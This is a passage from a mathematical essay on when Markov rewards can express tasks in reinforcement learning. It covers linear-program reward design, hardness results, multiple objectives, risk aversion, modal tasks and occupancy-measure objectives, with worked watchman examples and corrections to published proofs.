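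The pseudocode puts no bound on the rewards, which causes trouble in practice. If some reward achieves a margin of 1, ten times that reward achieves a margin of 10. The program is therefore unbounded for every expressible task, and a solver will report that instead of returning a reward. Restricting each reward to the range from −1 to 1 fixes this and excludes no task, since any reward can shrink to fit without changing the ranking of policies. (If every policy is acceptable, the fringe is empty and any constant reward will do.)

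### The watchman's program by hand

In the alternating environment with $\gamma = 0.5$, only two reward differences matter. The first, $D_0 = R(s_0,a_1) - R(s_0,a_2)$, is how much more reward the agent gets for checking the first lock than for walking past it. The second, $D_1$, is the same difference at the second door. Rewards are between −1 and 1, so both differences are between −2 and 2.

Suppose the task is "action 1 in the first state, anything in the second". The acceptable policies are $\pi_{11}$ and $\pi_{12}$, and the fringe is $\pi_{21}$ and $\pi_{22}$. The equality requires $\tfrac{2}{3} D_1 = 0$, and both inequalities then reduce to $\epsilon \le \tfrac{4}{3} D_0$. The largest possible $D_0$ is 2, so the margin is 8/3. One reward that achieves it gives 1 for checking the first lock, −1 for walking past it, and 0 for either action at the second door.

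For the exclusive-or set, the fringe is $\pi_{11}$ and $\pi_{22}$. The equality requires $\tfrac{4}{3} D_0 = \tfrac{2}{3} D_1$. Comparing $\pi_{12}$ with $\pi_{22}$ gives $\epsilon \le \tfrac{4}{3} D_0$, and comparing it with $\pi_{11}$ gives $\epsilon \le -\tfrac{2}{3} D_1$, which by the equality is $\epsilon \le -\tfrac{4}{3} D_0$. These two upper limits are negatives of each other, so $\epsilon$ cannot exceed 0 and the algorithm reports that no reward exists.

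For the task of checking at least one lock, the fringe contains only $\pi_{22}$. The margin is 0 under the equal criterion. Under the range criterion, $\epsilon$ can be at most the smaller of $\tfrac{4}{3} D_0$ and $\tfrac{2}{3} D_1$, which allows a margin of 4/3.

By linear-programming duality, the best margin under the range criterion is the shortest distance between the convex hull of the acceptable occupancy vectors and that of the fringe vectors, measured as the sum of the absolute differences between entries. For the exclusive-or set, the hulls cross, so the distance is 0. When the margin is 0, the solver also returns the weights that make the hulls meet (one half on each policy for the exclusive-or set), so the designer can see which policies conflict.

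Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2022), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)*, suggest using the algorithms to test the state representation. If no reward exists, the state may leave out something the task depends on, as it does for the exclusive-or task.

### Why the fringe is enough

The program never mentions most of the unacceptable policies. With four states, three actions and one acceptable policy, there are 80 unacceptable policies but only 8 in the fringe, because a policy has $|S|(|A|-1)$ neighbors. (The bound in the published proof, $|A|$ times the number of acceptable policies, leaves out the number of states and would give 3 here. The corrected bound is still polynomial.)

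Every valid reward satisfies the program's constraints, because they are a subset of the ones that define the task. It is harder to show that a reward that ranks every acceptable policy above the whole fringe also ranks it above all the other unacceptable policies. Like the argument about the exclusive-or task, the proof uses the policy-improvement theorem and the fact that combining policies that are optimal from every state gives another such policy.

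1. Start from an acceptable policy and keep making improving changes, one state at a time, until the policy is optimal from every state. This must end, because no policy can recur. The start-state value never falls along the way. If the sequence left the acceptable set, it would land on a fringe policy at least as good as an acceptable one, which the reward rules out. So it ends at an acceptable policy $g^*$ that is optimal from every state.
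2. No unacceptable policy $b$ is optimal from every state. If one were, the designer could turn $g^*$ into $b$ by switching one state at a time, and every policy on the way would also be optimal. The first one outside the acceptable set would be a fringe policy that ties with $g^*$, which the reward again rules out.
3. Now take any unacceptable policy $b$ and make improving changes until it is optimal from every state. By step 2 it ends up in the acceptable set. Just before it first enters, it is a fringe policy with a start-state value at least as high as that of $b$. Every acceptable policy beats that fringe policy, so every acceptable policy beats $b$.

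Abel and colleagues make a similar argument but skip step 2, which handles ties between optimal policies. They assume that improving changes lead from an acceptable policy to any given optimal policy, but these changes are only guaranteed to reach some optimal policy.

The proof covers both criteria because it doesn't require the acceptable policies to tie, but it does require the designer to have classified every policy. If she has no opinion about some of them, a fringe policy may be one she doesn't mind, and requiring the acceptable policies to beat it could rule out a good reward. In that case, she has to compare the listed policies directly.

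### Orderings of policies and trajectories

The program for a policy ordering turns each strict comparison into an inequality with margin $\epsilon$ and each tie into an equality. It has no fringe, because policies that the designer leaves out of the ranking impose no constraints.

Suppose she ranks the watchman's policies $\pi_{11}$, $\pi_{21}$, $\pi_{12}$, $\pi_{22}$ from best to worst, so that checking only the second door beats checking only the first. The gaps between neighbors in the ranking are $\tfrac{4}{3}D_0$, $\tfrac{2}{3}D_1 - \tfrac{4}{3}D_0$ and $\tfrac{4}{3}D_0$. The smallest gap is largest when $D_1$ takes its maximum value of 2 and $D_0 = \tfrac{1}{2}$, which makes all three gaps 2/3. The rewards for checking and skipping are then 1/4 and −1/4 at the first door, and 1 and −1 at the second. The four policies have values 1, 1/3, −1/3 and −1. Discounting gives the second door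 half the weight of the first, so its difference in reward must be four times as large to reach this margin.

The program is even simpler for trajectories. It replaces the occupancy vector with a vector of discounted counts, whose entry for a state–action pair adds up $\gamma^t$ over the steps at which the sequence contains that pair, and it doesn't need the transition probabilities. With $N = 3$, the watchman visits the first door at the steps weighted 1 and 1/4. Suppose the designer prefers a late check to an early one, and two checks to none, whatever he does at the second door. The return from the late check minus that from the early one is $-\tfrac{3}{4}D_0$, and the return from two checks minus that from none is $\tfrac{5}{4}D_0$. These cannot both be positive, so the program returns 0.

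The published inequality for the trajectory version mistakenly requires the difference between two returns to be at most $\epsilon$, so raising the margin $\epsilon$ loosens the constraint. A correct implementation requires the difference to be at least $\epsilon$.

### Polynomial in what?

Abel and colleagues conclude that a designer can find a reward, or learn that none exists, in polynomial time. That is, the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input, which includes the task written out policy by policy or trajectory by trajectory.

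The list of acceptable policies can be enormous. With 20 states and two actions, the task "action 1 in the first state, anything elsewhere" has $2^{19}$ = 524,288 acceptable policies, although the designer can describe it in one line. A complete policy ordering would have to rank over a million policies. The algorithm is efficient relative to the length of a list that the designer may never be able to write down. Abel and Ho acknowledge a gap of this kind, remarking that starting from preferences raises questions of computational complexity and description length, which research on goals has mostly neglected.

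Some large sets have a short description that makes the linear program unnecessary. The set in this example contains every policy that chooses only allowed actions in each state. If every policy visits every state, the reward that Skalse and Abate use, 0 for allowed actions and −1 for others, expresses this set. The equal criterion allows only sets of this kind in such an environment, so the linear program is useful mainly for range criteria, orderings and environments where some policies never reach some states.

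The problem can be hard even when the task has a short description, though. Banihashem, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*, also describe the task by listing the allowed actions for each state, but they start from an existing reward and look for the smallest change, measured by Euclidean distance, that makes every near-optimal deterministic policy admissible. Unlike under the equal criterion, admissible policies may be far from optimal. Finding some suitable reward is easy, but finding the one closest to the original is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm for it is known. Even approximating the size of the smallest change to within a factor of roughly the square root of the number of state–action pairs is NP-hard. The designer can steer the agent toward any admissible policy, the size of the change depends on which one, and there may be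 exponentially many.

The difficulty disappears when actions do not affect transitions, as with the watchman, because the designer can then treat each door separately. Suppose the existing reward is 1 for walking past the first door and 0 for checking it, and the designer wants the value of checking to be higher by 0.1. Banihashem and colleagues multiply values by $1-\gamma$, which gives the first door a weight of 2/3, so the reward for checking must be 0.15 higher than the reward for walking past. The smallest change that achieves this moves both rewards by the same amount, raising the reward for checking to 0.575 and lowering the reward for walking past to 0.425.

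### Rewards with only a few possible values

The polynomial-time result also assumes that rewards can be any real number. Abel and colleagues prove that if rewards can only be 0 or 1, deciding whether some reward function satisfies a list of policy comparisons is NP-hard. They do this by translating 3-SAT, a known hard problem, into a question about rewards. The problem in 3-SAT is to decide whether some assignment of truth values satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause requires at least one of three true-or-false statements to hold.

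In the translation, the agent makes a single choice in the start state, and each action leads at random to one of several final states with rewards of 0 or 1. A policy is then an action, and its value is an average of final rewards.

- Two actions lead to two fixed final states. The designer ranks the second above the first, which forces their rewards to be 1 and 0.
- Every variable has two final states, one for "true" and one for "false", and an action that reaches each with probability 1/2. The designer ranks this action strictly between the two fixed ones, so exactly one of its final states has reward 1. This encodes the variable's truth value.
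- Every clause has an action that leads with equal probability to the final states of its three statements. The designer ranks it above the action worth 0, so at least one of the three statements must be true.

A reward that satisfies the whole list is therefore a solution to the 3-SAT problem. The published proof uses a restricted form of 3-SAT in which no clause mixes plain and negated variables. It handles the negated clauses incorrectly, requiring one of the three negated statements to be false instead of true. Ranking every clause's action above the action worth 0 corrects this error and makes the restriction unnecessary.

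With real-valued rewards the same list is trivial to satisfy, because the designer can give 1/2 to every "true" and "false" state. The problem is hard only because the designer must otherwise pick one or the other.

The result is about policy orderings. Sets of acceptable policies under the equal criterion don't have this problem when every policy visits every state and the reward can depend on the action. In that case, the 0 and −1 reward can express every set that any reward can.

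### One reward for several environments

A designer may not know which environment the agent will face, or may want one reward for both a simulator and the real world. If there are finitely many candidate environments with the same states and actions, she can impose the constraints from every environment on a single reward vector and maximize a common margin. The program then finds a reward that expresses the task in all of them, if there is one. The proof about the fringe applies to each environment separately, so the algorithm needs no other changes.

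A common reward may not exist even when each environment has a suitable reward of its own. Abel and colleagues' example has three states, and the start state leads to $s_1$ or $s_2$ with equal probability. The agent should take $a_1$ in $s_1$ and $a_2$ in $s_2$. In one environment, $a_1$ keeps the agent in its current state and $a_2$ moves it to the other. In the second environment, the effects are swapped. The agent should therefore end up staying in $s_1$ in the first environment and in $s_2$ in the second. If rewards depend only on the state, $s_1$ must have a higher reward than $s_2$ in the first environment and a lower one in the second.

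This result depends on the restriction to state-based rewards. If rewards can depend on state–action pairs, giving 0 for the right action in $s_1$ and $s_2$ and −1 for the wrong one works in both environments. Abel and colleagues suspect that similar examples exist for richer rewards, and the watchman is one for policy orderings. Suppose the designer considers checking only the first lock and checking only the second equally good, and both better than checking neither. The first lock has total weight $1/(1-\gamma^2)$ and the second $\gamma/(1-\gamma^2)$, so the tie requires $D_0 = \gamma D_1$. At $\gamma = 0.5$, $D_1$ must be twice $D_0$, and at $\gamma = 0.9$ it must be about 1.11 times $D_0$. A reward can easily satisfy either condition alone, but only $D_0 = D_1 = 0$ satisfies both, and then checking neither ties as well. Letting the reward depend on the next state doesn't help, because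 the two environments have identical transitions.

Abel and colleagues conclude from their theorem that the designer must know precisely which environment the agent will inhabit. This is a fair conclusion for policy orderings, because the trade-offs between states depend on how often the agent visits them. But it is too strong for policy sets defined by which actions are allowed in each state, because one reward works under any transitions that let every policy reach every state.

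### How many tasks are expressible in practice

To see how common inexpressible tasks are, Abel and colleagues ran the algorithm on randomly drawn sets of acceptable policies in small environments, using 200 sets for each plotted point. The standard environment had four states, three actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and a fixed, randomly drawn transition function. They varied one property at a time: the number of actions, the number of states, the discount factor, the number of acceptable policies, the randomness of the transitions, or the "spread" of the set, meaning how much its policies differ.

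In nearly all settings, some sets were inexpressible. More sets were expressible under the range criterion than under the equal one, and the expressible fraction fell as sets grew larger. The clearest trend was that fewer sets were expressible when their policies differed more from one another. The experimenters controlled this spread by taking a reference policy and replacing its action in each state with a random one with some probability, which they raised to increase the spread.

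The theory predicts this, because two policies can form an expressible set only if they differ in a single state. Suppose every policy visits every state and the set consists of the reference policy and one variant, whose replacement actions may equal the old ones. The probability that the two differ in at most one of the four states is then about 98% at a coin weight of 0.1, 59% at 0.5 and 11% at 1. For a pair drawn uniformly from the 81 policies, it is 10%, because 324 of the 3,240 pairs differ in one state.

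The reported gap between the two criteria is harder to interpret. The appendix gives two as the default number of acceptable policies, but it also describes drawing the number at random. With two policies and rewards on state–action pairs, the criteria always agree. If one policy has a higher value, the designer can lower the reward for its action in a state where the two differ until their values tie, and this raises no other policy's value. So any gap must come from larger sets of acceptable policies or from a narrower form of reward. Abel and colleagues warn that the trends may be specific to the environments they chose.

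A second experiment tested whether an agent can learn from a reward that the algorithm designed. The environment was the textbook four-by-three grid with the fire cell. On each move, the agent had a 0.35 probability of slipping in one of the two perpendicular directions. The acceptable set contained two very cautious policies, which next to the fire choose a move that cannot lead into it and rely on slipping to make progress. The agent used Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates from experience how good each action is in each state. It trained for 250 episodes of ten steps, and the experimenters averaged the results over 50 runs.

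With the designed reward, the agent's policy quickly came to match an acceptable one. With the usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it ended up slightly short of a match. This confirms that the designed reward works, but it is weak evidence of which reward is better, because the score measured similarity to the two cautious policies, and the usual reward makes somewhat different policies optimal. The designed reward also had an advantage because its designer had to know every transition probability and write out the good policies in advance.

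### Designing for speed as well as meaning

A program that maximizes the margin picks one of many rewards that express the task, and the choice affects how fast an agent learns. Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022) study this effect for a single target policy in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*. Their program keeps rewards between −1 and 1 and requires the target action to beat every alternative in every state by at least a margin $\delta$. This gives $|S|(|A|-1)$ comparisons, as many as the policy has neighbors. Each one compares the values of two actions in one state, whereas the fringe program compares the values of policies from the start state. The reward must also make the target policy optimal at a second, smaller discount factor, because an agent should learn the right behavior sooner if it can find it without looking far ahead.

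On a version of the same textbook grid, only about 5,000 of 10 million random rewards made the target policy optimal, and learning speed varied widely among those 5,000. The program's reward was −0.0223 per step, 0.6119 for the goal and −1 for the lava that replaces the fire. Over 100,000 steps, Q-learning preferred the target action 88,364 times with this reward and 83,666 times with the textbook reward of −0.04, 1 and −1, a modest gain of about 6%. The best results came from an intermediate value of the second discount factor, not the smallest.

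The differences were larger on a chain of 60 states with the goal at the far end. Adding a constant bonus at every third state slowed learning compared with a reward that had only a step penalty and a goal reward. The program designed bonuses that rose toward the goal, and these sped up learning. Sowerby and colleagues conclude that rewarding intermediate progress helps only if the amounts are right.

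*Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) adds the aim of making rewards easy to interpret. It starts from an existing reward and searches for a new one that is nonzero in only a few states, which a domain expert may supply as subgoals. The new reward must keep a chosen subset of the originally optimal policies optimal, and using only a subset reduces the number of constraints. Choosing the states is a discrete problem, which the paper solves with a greedy method. It then looks for the most informative reward among those that qualify.

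Less is known about extending the programs to several rewards with thresholds. Miura gives the exact condition for when such rewards exist but no algorithm, and leaves the complexity open. Testing the condition is straightforward. For each unacceptable policy, a linear program can look for a reward and a threshold that exclude it and keep all the acceptable ones. But checking only the fringe is no longer enough, because the proof for a single reward follows changes that improve the policy under that reward, and several rewards give no single direction of improvement. The designer has to check every unacceptable policy on her list. Finding the smallest number of rewards needed is a further problem.

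## Several objectives, risk, and what the agent could have done

Miura's thresholds are one rule for judging a policy by several rewards at once. A designer might instead give one reward absolute priority over another, or judge a policy by whichever reward it does worst on. Skalse and Abate show that a single Markov reward can replace such a rule only in special cases. They show the same limit for expressing aversion to risk, and for tasks that concern what the agent could do, whether or not it does it.

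In their definition, scalarizing several rewards and a rule for combining them means finding one reward that ranks all stationary policies, including randomized ones, in the same order as the original rewards and rule do. The environment and discount factor must stay the same.

### Only weighted sums

Their first theorem states that if a single Markov reward can express a rule for combining the rewards $R_1, \dots, R_k$, then a weighted sum $w_1 R_1 + \dots + w_k R_k$ can express the same rule. The proof uses the polytope of occupancy vectors.

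1. Suppose the reward $R$ ranks policies as the rule does. Two policies with the same value under every $R_i$ tie under the rule, so they tie under $R$.
2. Start from an occupancy vector in the interior of the polytope. A short move in any direction within the polytope leads to the occupancy vector of another policy. If the move leaves the value under every $R_i$ unchanged, then by step 1 it leaves the value under $R$ unchanged.
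3. So the value under $R$ is a linear function that can change only when the value under some $R_i$ changes. By linear algebra, it is a weighted sum of those values plus a constant, which doesn't affect the ranking.

The published proof starts from an arbitrary policy and relies on a lemma that the set of occupancy vectors is open, meaning that any policy's vector can be changed slightly in every direction without leaving the set. The lemma is false because the watchman's rectangle includes its edges and corners, but the proof needs only one interior point. Step 1 also needs the rule to rank policies with the same values equally, an assumption the formal definition leaves out. Otherwise a rule could ignore the rewards and rank policies by something unrelated.

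The watchman example shows how common rules fail. Suppose one reward gives 3/4 for checking the first lock and another gives 3/2 for checking the second. If the watchman checks the first lock with probability $p$ and the second with probability $q$, his values under these two rewards at $\gamma = 0.5$ are $p$ and $q$, respectively. A Markov reward that scalarizes a rule has to rank policies by a weighted sum of $p$ and $q$.

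| Rule | Order of the four deterministic policies | Can a weighted sum give this order? |
|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic: compare $p$, and use $q$ only to break ties | $\pi_{11} > \pi_{12} > \pi_{21} > \pi_{22}$ | Yes, with weights 2 and 1 |
| Maximin: compare the smaller of $p$ and $q$ | $\pi_{11} > \pi_{12} = \pi_{21} = \pi_{22}$ | No |
| Count how many of $p$ and $q$ reach 1/2 | $\pi_{11} > \pi_{12} = \pi_{21} > \pi_{22}$ | Yes, with equal weights |
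| Maximize $q$ subject to $p \ge 1/2$; below that floor, compare $p$ | $\pi_{11} > \pi_{12} > \pi_{21} = \pi_{22}$ | No |

Under maximin, the three-way tie forces both weights to be zero, so $\pi_{11}$ ties as well. Under the rule with a floor, the tie between $\pi_{21}$ and $\pi_{22}$ forces the weight on $q$ to be zero, but $\pi_{11}$ can beat $\pi_{12}$ only if that weight is positive.

The other two rules fail only when the ranking includes randomized policies. Lexicographic priority requires $p = 0.51$, $q = 0$ to beat $p = 0.5$, $q = 1$, so the weight on $p$ must be more than 100 times the weight on $q$. Replacing 0.51 with 0.501 raises the required ratio to more than 1,000, and no finite ratio is large enough for every such pair. Counting the thresholds a policy meets produces only the scores 0, 1 and 2. A weighted sum changes continuously as the policy changes, so it can't take only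 three values unless it is constant.

A designer who ranks only deterministic policies, as Abel and colleagues do, can always express lexicographic priority with a Markov reward, because there are finitely many such policies and a large enough weight on the first reward outweighs any difference in the second. Even among deterministic policies, a Markov reward can't always express a ranking by how many thresholds each policy meets. With Miura's two thresholds for the exclusive-or task, $\pi_{12}$ and $\pi_{21}$ meet both and the other two policies meet one each, and no Markov reward can express that ranking.

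Skalse and Abate list only one exception in which maximin becomes trivial, when one reward has the lowest value for every policy. They miss the case of two rewards that rank policies identically. For example, if a policy's values under the two rewards are $p$ and $2p - 1/2$, neither is always the lower, but the smaller of the two rises with $p$, so either reward alone ranks policies as maximin does.

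### The parallel with Harsanyi's theorem

John Harsanyi proved a similar result in 1955. Suppose a group and each of its members rank lotteries over outcomes by expected utility, and the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever each member's expected utility is the same under both. Then the group's utility is a linear combination of the members' utilities. The members' utilities correspond to the separate rewards, the outcomes to trajectories, and the group's utility to the single reward.

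Harsanyi assumed finitely many outcomes and a ranking of all lotteries over them. An environment can have infinitely many trajectories, and its policies produce only some of the possible lotteries. Skalse and Abate note that Harsanyi's theorem does not hold in general under these weaker conditions, so their result needs its own proof. Their result holds because a policy's value depends on its trajectories only through a finite occupancy vector.

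The parallel also shows which premise a designer with a maximin rule rejects. If one policy earns only the first reward and another earns only the second, she prefers a coin toss between them to either policy, but an expected utility can never rank the coin toss above both.

### When maximin needs memory

According to Skalse and Abate, maximin fails because it may require the agent to remember which reward it has less of, whereas a Markov reward always has an optimal stationary policy. Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, give an example. The agent's first step earns 4 units of one reward or 4 of the other, with equal probability. Either way it arrives in the same state, where it chooses which reward to collect 4 more units of. An agent that remembers its first reward can always choose the other one.

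Vamplew and Foale take the minimum of the two totals in each episode and then average over episodes. Skalse and Abate take the minimum of the two expected totals. These can give different values for an agent that chooses what to do by tossing a coin.

| Choice in the second state | Average of each episode's minimum | Minimum of the expected totals |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same reward | 2 | 2 |
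| Toss a fair coin | 2 | 4 |
| The reward it lacks | 4 | 4 |

Under Skalse and Abate's definition, flipping a coin works as well as memory, both here and in general. The occupancy vector of a policy with memory satisfies the same balance between visits and arrivals as any other policy's, so it lies in the same polytope. Some stationary randomized policy therefore has the same occupancy vector and the same expected rewards. A rule that depends only on expected rewards may require randomization, which no Markov reward can make necessary, but it requires memory only if the agent must be deterministic. The per-episode version can require memory even when the agent is allowed to randomize.

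### Aversion to risk

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent maximizes expected return regardless of risk. Skalse and Abate give the example of a choice between a certain 5 and a gamble that pays 11 with probability one half and otherwise nothing. The gamble has the higher expectation, 5.5, but many people would take the 5. Economists model this preference with a concave utility function, which rises more slowly as the amount grows. With a square-root utility, the certain 5 has utility $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$ and the gamble has expected utility $\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{11} \approx 1.66$, so the certain 5 is preferred.

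By Skalse and Abate's second theorem, if $\gamma \ge 0.5$ and two rewards rank all infinite sequences of state–action pairs the same way, then one return is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. Every increasing transformation preserves the ranking, so a designer can only transform the return under a reward $R_1$ into the return under a second reward $R_2$ if the transformation is affine. The usual risk-averse utilities (logarithmic, exponential, quadratic and power functions such as the square root) are not affine. For example, the designer cannot find an $R_2$ whose return on every trajectory is the square root of the return under $R_1$.

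There is a shorter proof than their geometric one. When $\gamma \ge 0.5$, every number from 0 to $1/(1-\gamma)$ is a sum of distinct powers of $\gamma$, as in binary notation when $\gamma = 0.5$. Rescale both rewards so that the worst state–action pair earns 0 and the best earns 1, and take any other pair that earns, say, 0.3 under $R_1$. Some sequence of only best and worst pairs has the same return under $R_1$ as repeating this pair forever, so the two sequences must also tie under $R_2$. The sequence of best and worst pairs has the same return under both rewards, so $R_2$ must also give the other pair 0.3.

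Skalse and Abate leave open whether the theorem needs $\gamma \ge 0.5$. It holds down to 1/3, because one can still determine each pair's reward by comparing a sequence that starts with it to one that starts with the best or worst pair, with suitable mixtures of best and worst pairs after the first step. Below 1/3, the theorem fails if there are at least three state–action pairs. For example, with $\gamma = 0.2$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the discounted rewards after any step total at most 0.25 at that step. Rewards of 0, 0.4 and 1 therefore rank sequences in the same way as rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, since in both cases the sequence with the higher reward at the first step where they differ ranks higher. But the two returns are not affine functions of each other. This failure matters little in practice, since discount factors are typically 0.9 or higher.

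A more important limit is that the theorem covers all conceivable sequences, including ones the environment can't produce. In a tree-shaped environment, only one path leads to each state, so the state already records the history, and the designer can transform the return however she likes. The choice between 5 and the gamble is such an environment if the agent faces it only once, and using rewards of $\sqrt{5}$ and $\sqrt{11}$ instead of 5 and 11 solves the problem.

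This stops working when the agent can reach the same choice with different amounts already collected. If it has collected $w$ so far, it should compare $\sqrt{w+5}$ for the certain 5 with $\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{w+11} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{w}$ for the gamble. With $w = 0$, it should take the certain 5. With $w = 20$, the gamble is slightly better, 5.02 against 5. The preference switches at $w = 10.125$. If the state doesn't include $w$, a Markov reward can't make the agent decline the gamble below that amount and take it above.

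Skalse and Abate think the stricter test on all sequences is the relevant one. To exploit a tree, the designer needs detailed knowledge of the environment, and the resulting reward would lead to different behavior in other environments.

### Adding the reward so far to the state

The natural fix is to add the accumulated reward to the state. Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, credit this idea to Bäuerle and Ott, who introduced it in 2011 for a measure of risk, and note that Kreps outlined a similar quantity in 1977. They call the accumulated reward the stock. The stock starts at some value $c_0$, and each reward $r$ changes it from $c$ to $(c + r)/\gamma$. Dividing by $\gamma$ expresses past rewards in the units of the current step.

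Now let $f$ be the utility that the designer wants to apply to the total return. Pires and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, maximizing expected utility is equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning on the enlarged state, with a new discount factor $\alpha$ and the reward

$$\alpha f(c_{t+1}) - f(c_t) + (1-\alpha) f(0)$$

Without discounting, $\alpha$ is 1 and the reward at each step is the increase in utility. These increases add up to the utility of the final total minus that of the starting stock. The agent that has already collected 20 earns $\sqrt{25} - \sqrt{20} \approx 0.53$ from the certain 5 and about 0.55 on average from the gamble. An agent with nothing earns 2.24 from the certain 5 and 1.66 on average from the gamble.

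With discounting, the utility $f$ must satisfy $f(\gamma c) = \alpha f(c) + (1-\alpha) f(0)$ for every $c$. The square root does, with $\alpha = \sqrt{\gamma}$, but an exponential utility does not. If the horizon is infinite, the guarantee also requires $f$ to have a bounded slope, which excludes the square root because its slope is infinite at 0. The stock can also be a vector with one entry per reward. The minimum of several totals satisfies both conditions, so a single Markov reward on the enlarged state can express the per-episode version of maximin.

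Other measures of risk take an extra step. Bäuerle and Ott wanted to maximize conditional value-at-risk, the average return over the worst fraction $\tau$ of outcomes. With $\tau = 1/2$, the gamble scores 0 and the certain option 5. This is not an expected utility, but for a return $G$ it equals the largest value, over all starting stocks $c_0$, of

$$-c_0 + \tfrac{1}{\tau}\, \mathbb{E}[\min(c_0 + G,\, 0)]$$

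For each $c_0$, the agent can maximize the expectation as an expected utility on the enlarged state, and an outer search finds the best $c_0$. With $c_0 = -5$, the certain option never falls short, so it scores 5. The gamble falls short by 5 half the time, so it scores $5 - 2 \times 2.5 = 0$.

Some objectives have no such reward even on the enlarged state. One from Pires and colleagues treats any chance of a negative return as equally unacceptable. It ranks a 1% chance of a loss the same as a guaranteed loss, whereas an expected utility would rank the 1% chance higher. Their method, which tracks the whole distribution of returns, not only its average, can still optimize this objective when the horizon is finite and there is no discounting.

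In *Decoupling Time and Risk*, Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) remove the restriction on how the utility scales by letting the policy depend on the time step as well as the stock. This allows exponential utilities with discounting, but the horizon must be finite and known. For infinite horizons, they bound the error of an approximation that follows the risk preferences up to a planning horizon and then switches to a stationary, risk-neutral policy.

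Tracking the stock also has a practical drawback, because the agent must keep receiving rewards after training, which an ordinary agent with a fixed policy doesn't need. Vamplew and Foale point out that training a robot may require thermal cameras, motion capture or accelerometers to compute the reward, and these may be missing where the robot works. They suggest training a model to predict the rewards, but that changes the best policy. Suppose the agent in their example can also choose a safe route that always earns 3 units of each reward. With real rewards, it should take the original route, which earns 4. If a model instead predicts the average first reward, 2 units of each, the agent can't tell which second choice is better, so the original route earns only 2 and the agent should take the safe one. Vamplew and Foale therefore recommend training the agent with the predicted rewards from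 the start if it will have to rely on them later.

### One reward or several?

In 2022, Vamplew and others replied to a paper by Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, arguing that scalar reward is not enough as a foundation for general intelligence. Skalse and Abate's theorems settle only part of this dispute. If the states and discount factor are fixed, a single Markov reward can replace several rewards and a rule for combining them only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum.

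Enlarging the state helps with some rules that apply to the totals of each episode. A single reward can then be enough for learning, although the designer still has to measure each component to update the stock. Enlarging the state doesn't help with rules that apply to expected totals, such as maximin, because even a reward that depends on the whole history can't rank a coin toss between two policies above both policies. The theorems don't show that an intelligent agent needs objectives of this kind.

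### Tasks about what is possible

A reward depends on what happens, but some instructions are about what could happen. Skalse and Abate give the example "you should always be able to return to the start state", which an agent can obey without ever returning. They call such tasks modal, after the philosophical term for facts about what is possible or necessary.

Formally, a modal reward is a function of the state, the action and the environment's transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate's third theorem shows that in any given environment, some ordinary Markov reward ranks all policies as the modal reward does, because filling in the transition probabilities gives an ordinary reward. It also shows that no single ordinary reward does this in every environment, unless the modal reward is vacuous. This second part is true by definition, because they call a modal reward vacuous if some ordinary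 reward matches it in every environment. The theorem therefore leaves open whether natural instructions are vacuous.

A small example shows that no single Markov reward function can express the instruction about returning in every environment. A watchman starts in a corridor next to a vault. Action $a_1$ takes him into the vault or keeps him there, and $a_2$ keeps him in the corridor. In one building, $a_2$ also lets him out of the vault. In the other, the door locks behind him and neither action gets him out. Each step in the vault earns 1 if he can get back to the corridor and −1 if he can't. At $\gamma = 0.5$, going in and staying there is worth 1 in the first building and −1 in the second, while staying in the corridor is worth 0 in both.

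Each of these two policies produces the same states and actions in both buildings. Any ordinary reward therefore gives each policy the same value in both, so it cannot rank the two policies in opposite orders in the two buildings. The same holds for rewards that depend on the whole history, and for several rewards combined by any rule. The fix that works for risk fails here because the watchman who never tries the door has no record of whether it is locked.

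Skalse and Abate do not think a separate reward for each environment is enough. The designer would have to list every state from which the agent can return, and they argue that a method that needs a model of the environment is arguably not reinforcement learning. By that standard, the linear programs that Abel and colleagues use to design rewards would not qualify either. The objection is much stronger for large or unknown environments, since a routine graph search can produce the list in a small, known one.

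Skalse and Abate connect modal tasks to research on side effects, the unwanted changes an agent makes because its reward doesn't mention them. Victoria Krakovna, Alex Turner and others have proposed algorithms to avoid such effects. Skalse and Abate see this work as a way to make an agent's behavior more robust to a misspecified reward, and think its aims are naturally stated in modal terms. Modal instructions may also help when a simulator is inaccurate. If the simulator makes an unsafe state look harder to enter than it is, an agent that avoids only unsafe states may pass close to it. Instructing the agent to avoid any state from which it could quickly reach an unsafe one gives it a margin for error.

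They also sketch, but do not test, a way to learn modal tasks without a model. Alongside its main task, the agent learns how well it could do at auxiliary tasks, such as getting back to the start, and the main reward depends on these estimates. For example, to keep the agent away from danger, the designer can define an auxiliary task that gives a reward of 1 for entering an unsafe state, with a discount factor of 0.7, and subtract its optimal value from the main reward. If the episode ends at the unsafe state, the penalty is 1 when the agent is one step away, 0.7 at two steps and 0.49 at three.

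One way to express the instruction that the agent must stay able to return is to multiply the main reward by a number that is 0 when the agent can no longer get back. This works only if the main reward is never negative. If every step gives a reward of −1, an agent that makes its return impossible gets 0 per step instead, so the reward encourages what the designer wanted to prevent.

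## Objectives that are nonlinear in how often states are visited

Maximin over expected totals depends on a policy only through its occupancy measure, yet a single Markov reward can rarely replace it. Many other objectives also depend only on the occupancy measure. The general problem is to find a policy $\pi$ that maximizes $F(d_\pi)$, where $d_\pi = (1-\gamma)\rho_\pi$ is the occupancy measure scaled so that its entries sum to 1, and $F$ maps such vectors to numbers. Each entry of $d_\pi$ is the share of discounted time the agent spends on one state–action pair.

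In ordinary reinforcement learning, $F$ is linear, with $F(d) = R \cdot d$. Convex reinforcement learning allows any concave $F$, meaning that $F$ at the average of two vectors is at least the average of $F$ at each. (The name comes from the equivalent problem of minimizing a convex cost.) *General-utility* reinforcement learning does not require $F$ to be concave. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) presents the three as a hierarchy in which the widest class requires only that $F$ be differentiable.

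### Tasks of this form

| Task | Function to maximize |
|---|---|
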